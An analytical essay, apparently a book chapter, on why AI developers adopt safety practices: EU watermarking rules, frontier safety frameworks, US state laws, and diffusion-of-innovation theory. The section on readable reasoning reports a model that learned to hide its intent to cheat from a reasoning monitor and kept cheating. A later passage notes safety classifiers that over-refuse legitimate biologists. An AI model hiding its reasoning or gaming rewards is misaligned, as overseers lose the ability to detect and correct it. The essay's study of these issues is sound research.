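The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market four more months. That period ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

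The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) states that the code is voluntary, but the code describes how to meet a legal duty. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, including several other major developers. The law changed the payoffs in the same way as the 3-point fine in the invented example.

The way developers have complied also suggests that they were at least partly in a prisoner's dilemma. Google put watermarks into Gemini's text in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not follow. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also fit a gap like the one in the second industry, where one company adopts and nobody is willing to be second. If the gap were the whole explanation, companies should have been willing to mark text everywhere once their main competitors had agreed to do it in Europe. OpenAI instead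 chose to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and let business customers who build on its models opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

Anthropic is marking text worldwide, but only because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the marks to one region, and it says it will keep evaluating other approaches. Neither decision looks like one made by a company that had only been waiting for others to join. OpenAI does have a reason unrelated to competition, as it describes text watermarking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* as an early technology with significant limitations.

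The law can't make marks universal either. People can run open-weight models on their own computers and turn off the watermark, and OpenAI's text outside the EU is still largely unmarked. Many readers also have no way to check a mark, a problem Ball calls "Machine-Only Transparency".

Labels for images are closer to the assurance game. Developers can attach a signed note to a file under a shared standard called C2PA, which camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software also use. Any compatible program can read the note. Each new adopter therefore gives websites more reason to display the labels, and each website that displays them makes the notes more useful. OpenAI combines these notes with SynthID watermarks in images and is extending the combination to audio, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*. The watermark helps when someone has removed the note.

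Even so, some developers may gain from leaving images unlabelled. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. Customers who make advertisements might therefore prefer a tool that doesn't label its images.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

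"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" recommended that developers avoid training a model's reasoning to look good, even if this means giving up some performance, which it called the "monitorability tax". In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere jointly asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the readability of models' reasoning. Early in 2026, four of the largest developers let METR read the unedited reasoning of their best internal models, so these developers evidently still thought it worth examining.

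At present, the restraint that keeps a model's reasoning readable mostly benefits the developer that practises it. Engineers who can read the reasoning can find out why the model failed a test or broke a customer's program, even if every competitor's model is opaque. The developer therefore benefits without a critical mass of other adopters.

That could change if models worked much better when they reasoned in activations instead of words. Suppose that readable reasoning is worth 2 points to a developer, and that a developer with an opaque model takes business worth *a* points from a competitor with a readable one. If the competitor stays readable, a developer gets 2 by staying readable and *a* by switching. If the competitor switches, the developer gets 2 − *a* by staying readable and 0 by switching. When *a* is 1, both developers stay readable whatever the other does. When *a* is 3, they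 face a prisoner's dilemma in which both switch and each gets 0 instead of 2.

An agreement would be most useful before that point, while companies give up little by keeping it. But companies can't easily tell whether a competitor has trained on its models' reasoning. Outside evaluators could check training records and test whether hiding the reasoning from a monitor makes cheating harder to catch. They would also have to consider that readable reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

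### Promises that depend on competitors

Several frontier safety frameworks now allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards were not ready.

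A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a competitor already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a second unprotected model may add little danger, while the careful company loses business by holding its own back. But once one company has lowered its standards, every other company can make the same argument.

Granovetter's model can also describe how developers abandon a safeguard. Suppose ten developers have one, and each will drop it once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 9, one reckless release eventually leads all ten to drop the safeguard. If the developer with a threshold of 1 instead waits until two others have dropped it, only the first developer does. The EU's AI Office appears to want higher thresholds. Uuk reports that, at a meeting with developers in July 2026, the office said companies could invoke "marginal-risk" clauses only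 in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures.

Conditional promises to pause have a different weakness. If ten developers each promise to pause once the other nine have, every developer has a threshold of 9 and none pauses. A company that gives up an unconditional promise may remove the industry's only threshold of 0, though its promise might have achieved nothing anyway if no competitor had a threshold of 1.

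Signing at the same time avoids this problem because no company has to go first. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI jointly signed a White House commitment focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) also describes the accord as "morally binding", so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment more than a fine. That may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company would sign and then do as little as possible. Audits could strengthen the commitment if competitors learned the results.

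It isn't clear which game a pause would be. Companies that say they would slow down if others did are describing the assurance game, but a company that planned to race ahead during everyone else's pause would say the same thing to get the others to stop. A company's response to inspection would be more informative. A company that wants a general pause should welcome inspectors who can count its chips and check its training runs, since it needs the same information about its competitors.

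### Could safety research help reckless developers win?

If safety techniques cost something and only careful developers adopt them, better research could put careful developers at a disadvantage. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that it could even make a catastrophe more likely. The argument has four premises:

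1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Developers with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
3. Reckless developers are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers will adopt more new safety standards than reckless ones.

If researchers show that another safeguard is necessary but nobody enforces it, careful developers adopt it and slow down while reckless ones carry on. A lead attracts investment and helps a developer build the next model, so a small gap grows until the careful developers hardly matter. They would have stayed close enough to win sometimes if the research had been weak, whereas strong research combined with enforcement would have slowed everyone down. One proposed remedy is to spend more on policy and advocacy, preferably without cutting research.

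The argument can hold even if every technique works as intended, but whether it does hold depends on the numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a careful developer leads, *c* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *r* the risk if a reckless one leads. The overall risk is

*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

| Invented case | Careful developer leads (*q*) | Risk if it leads (*c*) | Risk if a reckless one leads (*r*) | Overall risk |
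|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, and falls far behind | 30% | 4% | 20% | 15.2% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, and falls slightly behind | 45% | 4% | 20% | 12.8% |
| The careful developer falls far behind, but the reckless one adopts a cheap part of it | 30% | 4% | 18% | 13.8% |

With these figures, the technique backfires only if it lowers the careful developer's chance of leading by about 19 percentage points or more. If the technique reduced the risk less, a much smaller drop would make it backfire.

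According to the essay, the second premise may be the weakest, and several safety techniques are counterexamples. RLHF made models more useful, so a developer that refused it would have fallen behind. Anthropic has made its classifiers far cheaper to run. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper can also lower reckless developers' thresholds for adopting it. The argument applies better to research that gives developers new reasons to delay a release, as dangerous-capability evaluations did with OpenAI's Astra.

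The author also considers whether investors and customters might reward caution. Businesses may prefer a developer that doesn't leak their data, for example, but a developer can keep data secure without protecting against a catastrophe. The author argues that if investors cared much about safety, they would be pushing for stronger rules. Reckless developers might also suffer failures that set them back, but a misaligned model might hide its faults until it was too late.

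The author argues that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, citing the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. That dispute was about which military uses Anthropic would accept, so it is weak evidence that technical safeguards harm a developer. The author also concedes that the leading developers have similar capabilities despite their different standards. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework and still trains some of the most capable models. This is evidence against caution having had a large effect on capabilities so far, though the author expects a gap to open later, when AI does more of the research.

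The fourth premise is true of only some safety measures. At the end of 2025, six of the twenty companies that had promised a frontier safety framework still hadn't published one, but nearly every developer used some form of RLHF. To test the argument, researchers could follow each new technique for two or three years, recording what it cost, which developers adopted it and whether those developers fell behind. With so few companies to compare, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of a safeguard from the effects of money or talent.

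Watermarks may offer a more direct test. Outside the EU, new Claude models mark their text and ChatGPT mostly does not, which is very close to the situation OpenAI asked its users about in 2023. If many people who use AI mainly for writing switched from Claude to ChatGPT after the marks appeared, and programmers did not, that would suggest a careful developer can lose a lot of business even by adopting a safeguard that readers can't see.

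## Do profit and law explain adoption better?

Profit and law explain some cases well. Developers adopted RLHF because customers preferred the result, and OpenAI held back a working text watermark and began marking text only when EU law required it. But twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by March 2025, before any of the four main laws on frontier AI required one, and few customers choose a model because of its developer's framework. Profit and law can give developers a reason to adopt something, but they don't explain who adopts it first or how the others learn what to do.

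### The rival account

On the rival account, a developer adopts a safety technique if it helps sell products, protects the company's reputation or is compulsory. On this view, little else matters, including opinion leaders and whether researchers and engineers understand each other.

This explanation is a serious challenge to diffusion theory because it explains many of the same cases with fewer ideas. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it to release a more capable model. OpenAI's superalignment team had nothing to sell, and reportedly got little of its promised computing power. A technique that mainly protects the rest of society, like the one in the invented accident example, won't pay for itself, so a developer interested only in profit won't adopt it.

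The account also predicts what companies will study. They should publish most on safety problems whose solutions make a better product.

### What companies research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in its best-fitting category, then considered three incentives for companies to work on each category. The research could improve a company's reputation, which helps it attract staff and customers. Regulation may require the research, now or later. The research may also improve the company's products.

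| Research area | Papers | Share | Main incentives, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes models much more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Attracts technical staff, and may indirectly lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Lets companies sell models for higher-stakes work |
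| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Helps companies satisfy regulators and show that a model is safe |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Few, since limits on autonomy could make a model less useful |

The other eight papers covered honesty, unlearning, designs meant to be safe from the start, and models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The companies had published nothing in scope on risks from interactions between AI systems, or on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

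The largest category fits the profit account, but the second largest, interpretability, fits less easily because most customers never see the research. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its popularity may reflect Anthropic's values and history rather than general commercial incentives. They credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers, but give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They also knew the counts when they judged the incentives, which makes it easy to find a reason for whatever companies had done.

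Counting papers measures research rather than use. The human feedback category includes debate, which no developer uses routinely. Some companies also evidently adopt techniques that they don't publish on. Control had no papers, yet the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now has a model monitor all its standard internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it monitors internal use live and can edit suspicious outputs, although the institute found no safety research by the company.

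The institute's newer count extends a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025. It uses different criteria from the 2024 study, so the two totals aren't comparable.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
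| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no safety research from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. All nine companies sell similar products, yet three of them produced 90 per cent of the research, which is odd if it is simply good business. Perhaps it is profitable only for companies that sell to cautious customers. Or perhaps the companies differ in what they care about, which should not matter if profit explains adoption.

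Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, measured safety's share of published research instead of the number of papers. A language model classified 378 posts and papers from their titles, and by this measure the safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment website. Another objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the published share is weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

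*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that business shapes this research. The researchers examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm done by products they sell.

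But the figure for universities was only 6 per cent, and they had no such products to protect. Sixteen per cent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of researchers who worry about human extinction, which is a matter of professional beliefs rather than profit. The papers on factual and coding errors do support the profit account, because paying customers notice those faults. Universities published about two and a half papers for every one from a company, but the numbers on these errors were almost equal, at 28 and 24.

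### Trading safety against usefulness

A developer may care about safety and still refuse to give up much usefulness for it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, describes such a developer in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

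Suppose that a developer will accept a slowdown of 4 per cent, and can choose among four measures with these invented costs and benefits.

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in the risk of a catastrophe | Reduction for each 1% of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 1% | 3 points | 3 |
| Extra testing | 3% | 6 points | 2 |
| Better security | 4% | 4 points | 1 |
| A longer public report | 1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 |

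The developer chooses monitoring and testing, which together use up the slowdown it will accept and lower the risk by 9 points. Someone who wants more safety could persuade the developer to accept a slowdown of 8 per cent, so that it could add better security and lower the risk by 13 points in total. Alternatively, researchers could reduce the slowdown from testing to 1 per cent and from security to 2 per cent, so that all three measures fit within the original limit.

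The model suits a developer that takes the danger seriously but has to hurry because of a competitor. It can also suit one that cares less, if employees who do care can bargain with it, for instance by threatening to leave. These employees would ask for the measures they thought most effective.

It works badly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy them, and if they can judge only what it publishes, it may produce the longer report and stop there, having reduced the risk by 0.2 points. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur and thinks the second may be more important. In the second, an outsider should ask what a measure costs and also how easily people can understand and verify it, which is close to Rogers's idea of observability. A measure that these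 people can see could therefore spread further than a more effective one they can't see.

### Can alignment work pay for itself?

If safety techniques made models better, developers would adopt them for profit and the budget would hardly matter. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, written soon after the Paris summit of February 2025, argues that they often do. It compares alignment with solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Its main evidence is RLHF, along with ten papers from 2023 to 2025.

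The ten papers are weaker evidence than they look. Four describe ways to get more mathematics, reasoning or planning problems right, which doesn't show that a technique for preventing dangerous behaviour has a negative alignment tax. A fifth averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which reduces the alignment tax without making it negative. AE Studio also picked successful examples, and it was asking for government support for the kind of neglected alignment research it does. One commenter worried that companies would collect such subsidies by relabelling ordinary capabilities work as safety work.

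Other evidence is mixed. In its early work on RLHF, Anthropic found gains in ability, but also conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. A negative alignment tax is clearly possible, and it was probably decisive in the adoption of RLHF, but there is no good reason to expect one for a filter that refuses dangerous requests or a test that can delay a launch.

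### Three pressures towards similarity

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three pressures make organisations in the same field more alike, even when the changes don't make them more efficient.

Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organisations that a company depends on. The EU's marking duty is a clear example, and companies' promises to governments in Seoul are a milder one. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they don't know what works. Nobody has established what a good safety framework looks like, so a company that needs one has a reason to start from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training, belong to the same networks and carry their standards from one employer to the next. The researchers who took RLHF to new companies may have brought beliefs about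 responsible development as well as practical skills.

DiMaggio and Powell also thought that early adopters often want to perform better, while later ones may mainly want to look legitimate. A late adopter would then want the recognisable parts of an innovation more than the demanding ones. This fits the frameworks that left out capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release. But those companies may also have left them out because they doubted that they would ever build a dangerous model.

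The pressures differ between countries. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba haven't published frameworks of their own, but all three have signed a Chinese set of commitments on AI security and safety, according to the Future of Life Institute.

This theory overlaps with Rogers's on imitation and professional networks, and with the rival account on the role of law. Unlike the profit account, it can explain why companies adopt practices that bring them no measurable gain. A defender of the profit account could reply that legitimacy is good for business, but would need to show that it brought in customers, staff or investment.

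### What the laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American state laws as following one template, which began with California's SB 53. The laws place their heaviest duties on companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | When they apply |
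|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | From 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
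| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU imposes general duties, so companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must keep a safety framework up to date, justify their decisions to the AI Office and keep their records for at least ten years.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is more specific about what developers must publish. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer's framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. If the company materially changes the framework, it has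 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is milder than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations.

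Illinois followed in July. An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text, also delays the framework duty until January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires anything like Illinois's annual audit.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover. EU fines can reach 3 per cent. A large developer could easily afford the California fine, so if it complies, it probably cares more about its reputation or its relations with the state than about the money.

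### Which came first?

Developers had usually started the practices before these laws required them.

| Practice | First adoption by a developer | First of the four laws to require something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023; twelve companies by March 2025 | EU, August 2025, for regulators; California, January 2026, for the public |
| Report on each new system | Meta's system cards, 2022 | EU, August 2025, for regulators; California, January 2026, for the public |
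| Hidden marks in text | Google, 2024 | EU, August 2026 |
| Outside assessors with long-term access | Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Illinois, January 2028, for audits of compliance |

With frameworks, the companies clearly influenced the law as well. A dozen of them had adopted METR's idea before California made it compulsory in SB 53. The Legislature wrote in the law that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of these developers reported consistently enough. The law also accepts a system card as the report on a new model.

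Companies can also adopt something because they expect a law. The EU's institutions were negotiating the AI Act when Anthropic published its framework, and had passed it by the time most other companies published theirs. A company that already has a workable practice can show regulators what to ask for. Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may prefer to design their own evaluations so that they fit existing work or are easy to pass. Based on the dates, companies did not simply wait until they had to act, but they may have acted to influence the rules.

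The laws seem to have affected the content of frameworks more than their number. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December 2025, although the EU duties began and California passed SB 53 in between. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. It covers cyberattacks, which California includes in its definition of catastrophic risk but Anthropic's original policy does not cover. In April 2026 Meta promised to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, as SB 53 requires large developers to do.

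Meta's new framework also replaced an instruction to stop development at the highest level of danger with "Develop with mitigations". SB 53 doesn't require a promise to stop, but it allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less. The law may have strengthened the parts of frameworks that it mentions while weakening the rest. Competition explains the weaker promises equally well, and companies have not shown how they weighed competition against legal risk.

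### Is relative advantage just another name for profit?

Relative advantage overlaps with profit, but Rogers's term is broader and depends on what the adopter believes. Iowa farmers, for example, may have planted hybrid corn before it was more profitable. An AI developer could also overestimate or underestimate the value of a technique. Actual profit would then be a poor predictor of the developer's decision, though perceived advantage might be a good one.

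The broader term, relative advantage, can easily make the theory circular. If someone says that RLHF spread because it had a large relative advantage, and the only evidence of that advantage is that it spread, the claim can't be tested. The profit account has the same problem once it includes reputation, because it can then explain any decision about an expensive safeguard by assuming that the company did or didn't think a better image was worth the price.

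Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the advantage separately, before they know the outcome. This is possible for RLHF because, well before most developers had adopted the method, OpenAI measured how much its contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers. Nobody has a comparable figure for frameworks. A researcher could look for one by asking business customers which documents they request before signing a contract, or by asking job applicants whether a company's safety policy affected their choice.

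Even a good measure of profit would leave part of the history of RLHF unexplained, because nearly all the early adopters had connections to the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper. Profit may explain why nearly everyone eventually adopted RLHF, while the movement of staff may explain why these companies adopted it first.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

California's limits allow a comparison between companies that the law covers and those it doesn't. NVIDIA and Cohere both published frameworks without capability thresholds. NVIDIA's revenue is far above $500 million, so if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, SB 53 will require it to describe how it defines thresholds. If companies covered by the law add thresholds and those below the limits don't, the law is the likely cause. If both groups add them at about the same time, imitation or professional norms become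 more plausible. Smaller companies may also add thresholds because they expect to grow past the limits, so researchers would have to ask them why they acted.

Removing a law would be even more informative. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a court struck down SB 53, companies that had published frameworks only because it required them to could withdraw or stop updating them. Companies that kept their frameworks would need another motive, though for those that operate in Europe it might just be the EU's rules.

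To test the profit account, researchers could look for techniques that are equally profitable but spread at different speeds. DPO might be an example, since it cost no more to use in May 2023 than in the autumn but caught on only after researchers had found the right settings. A defender of the profit account could reply that DPO wasn't profitable until then, so researchers would have to estimate each technique's profitability before looking at how fast it spread.

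Suppose engineers at several developers estimated the cost and commercial value of twenty new techniques, and researchers matched them into ten pairs with similar estimates. In each pair, one technique would be easier to try on a small scale. If only profit mattered, the easier one should spread faster in about half the pairs. The chance of it doing so in nine or more pairs would be about 1 per cent (11/1,024), so that result would be good evidence that trialability matters in its own right. Eight pairs would be weaker evidence, since the chance of eight or more would be about 5 per cent.

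## Does wide adoption show that a technique is good?

Wide adoption shows that many developers had a reason to use a technique, but the reason may have had little to do with safety. They may have wanted a better product, followed their competitors or obeyed a law. High scores on safety tests don't prove that a technique improves safety either, because more capable models score higher on many such tests anyway.

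Rogers came to criticise his own field for assuming that innovations are good. He also thought diffusion researchers were too quick to blame individuals, relied too much on people's memories, and paid too little attention to who gains and who loses. All four faults can mislead someone studying AI developers.

### Bottle feeding

Pro-innovation bias is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly and unchanged. Rogers traces it partly to the field's origins in research on hybrid corn, which he believed had been profitable for every farmer in the Iowa study. Sutch's findings cast doubt on that for the earliest adopters. Research sponsors also tended to favour innovations. An agricultural research centre sponsored the Iowa study, and the drug company Pfizer sponsored the tetracycline study. And failed innovations leave fewer traces for researchers to find.

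Rogers's most disturbing example is bottle feeding in poor countries. In the 1960s and 1970s, several multinational companies advertised infant formula across Latin America, Africa and Asia. They showed plump babies with young, beautiful mothers in their advertisements and sent employees in nurses' uniforms to promote formula on maternity wards. In many countries, the share of bottle-fed babies rose from 5 per cent to more than half.

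Infant formula was safe enough for a family with clean water and a good income. But the powder often cost up to a third of what a poor family earned, so parents diluted it, and many could not clean the bottles properly. Their babies fell ill with diarrhoea, a leading cause of infant death. Many parents blamed the evil eye, an envious glance from a stranger, so they saw no reason to give up the bottle. The formula companies had based their campaigns partly on diffusion research. By the late 1970s, diffusion researchers were studying how to persuade mothers to return to breastfeeding.

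A safety technique could also do harm if companies adopted it without the conditions that make it work. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, depend on staff who respond to new jailbreaks. Suppose a smaller company installs similar classifiers, never updates them, and releases a model it would have held back if it didn't trust them. The public might then be in more danger than if the company had never adopted classifiers.

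Pro-innovation bias can also make a sensible refusal look irrational. As Singhal and Law report, Rogers said in 1996 that he had seldom studied resistance to innovations, and that "resistance" might be a loaded word because it implies that people who don't adopt are unwise. Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests. A researcher who asked only what was stopping the company from adopting sparse autoencoders might look for cultural obstacles and miss the test results.

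### Alarm clocks

A training programme in Chicago tried to make Black men from the inner city more employable, partly by teaching them to be punctual, but had little success. Two psychologists, Caplan and Nelson, then found that only a quarter of the trainees had an alarm clock or a watch, and that the men depended on unreliable public transport to reach jobs in the suburbs. The psychologists suggested giving the trainees alarm clocks. The programme, which was spending thousands on training, rejected the idea as unrealistic.

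Rogers uses the case to illustrate individual-blame bias, the tendency to blame people for problems caused by the system around them. An observer of OpenAI's superalignment team might likewise conclude that its researchers were bad at getting their ideas used. If the reports about the missing computing power are right, better researchers would have had much the same difficulty. The same bias can lead people to blame an engineer for ignoring a safety technique when someone else with the same deadline, budget and bonus would have ignored it too. Sometimes another engineer would have acted differently, and Rogers doesn't suggest that researchers stop studying individuals.

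Blaming late adopters can also delay them further. Agricultural advisers who thought late adopters were stubborn stopped visiting them, so those farmers had even less information to act on. Safety researchers could make the same mistake if they assume that developers who publish no safety research aren't interested in it, and so never offer them usable code.

### What people remember

About 88 per cent of the 1,084 diffusion studies that Rogers had classified by 1968 were single surveys that typically asked people to recall when they had adopted something. Many researchers also used people's present attitudes to explain decisions made years earlier, although an attitude formed today can't have caused a past decision.

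AI researchers' memories are no more reliable. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning. One example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The author recalls a colleague justifying it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT's code and ideas later went into ChatGPT, but the author doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified launching it. The author also returned to an old post about criticising AI companies, found a strong vote against it from their own account, and could only guess at the reason.

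A company has more reason than a lone researcher to give a flattering account of why it adopted a technique. It may later say that it did so for safety when the aim was to please customers. Documents from the time are better evidence than later accounts. For instance, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT records that the company told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data. Without that record, people could more easily remember the early use of RLHF as mainly an effort to prevent harm.

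### Who bears the cost?

Diffusion researchers often counted adopters without asking what happened to everyone else. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* gives the example of a tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. Within several years of its release, 600 growers controlled production once divided among 4,000, and thousands of farm workers had lost their jobs. California kept its tomato industry, supposedly because of the machine, but the industry moved to an area better suited to a new variety of tomato, so the original growers seem to have gained nothing.

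A safety technique can also benefit one group at the expense of another. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to protect ChatGPT's users. A classifier that blocks weapons questions does not inconvenience most people but may obstruct a biologist several times a day. An average refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would look low even if nearly all the refusals fell on a few thousand scientists.

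These inequalities aren't inevitable. Rogers cites field experiments in India and Kenya in which researchers designed programmes around the needs of poorer farmers and narrowed their gap with richer farmers. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted organisations may help some biologists in the same way, though probably not those who work alone or for an unvetted institution.

### Fads, fashions and outside pressure

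Much of Rogers's criticism concerned how people study diffusion. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, asked the more basic question of when inefficient innovations spread and efficient ones fail. He contrasted the usual assumption that organisations choose what works with three other explanations.

| Explanation | Why organisations adopt | Possible example among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
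| Efficient choice | They judge for themselves that the innovation works | RLHF, once OpenAI had measured its benefits |
| Forced selection | A powerful outside body wants them to | Watermarks in text in the EU |
| Fashion | They are unsure what works and follow outside experts | Safety frameworks based on METR's ideas |
| Fad | They are unsure what works and copy one another | Safety frameworks modelled on Anthropic's or OpenAI's |

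The last three explanations don't require adopters to have good evidence, so a poor technique could spread in any of these ways. A good one could fail to spread if regulators demanded something else or leading companies ignored it. But Abrahamson also thought that the processes behind efficient and inefficient adoption could operate at the same time. A legally required watermark may work well, and a company that copies a competitor's framework may end up with a good one.

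The standard keyboard is a popular example of an inefficient innovation that survived. Rogers says Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to slow typists down, because the type bars of early typewriters jammed when people struck neighbouring keys too quickly. August Dvorak designed an alternative in 1932, after filming typists for years. His layout puts about 70 per cent of typing on the middle row, yet hardly anyone uses it. Economists dispute how much faster it is than the standard one, and Dvorak himself was involved in some of the tests that favoured it. If the economists are right, Rogers may have shown pro-innovation bias by accepting Dvorak's view that people were wrong to reject his keyboard.

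Fashions can also fade. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, describes them as temporary collective beliefs that "fashion setters" such as consultants and business schools spread among managers. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management fashion*, studied the fashion for quality circles, small groups of employees who met to solve problems at work. Articles about quality circles were emotional and enthusiastic while the fashion was growing, then more careful and qualified as it declined.

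Research on sparse autoencoders has followed a somewhat similar course, with great interest in 2024 and more sceptical papers from 2025. But the sceptical papers reported new experiments, so the change in tone could be a normal scientific response to new evidence. It would be a better sign of fashion if developers took up or dropped a technique when the evidence about it had not changed.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

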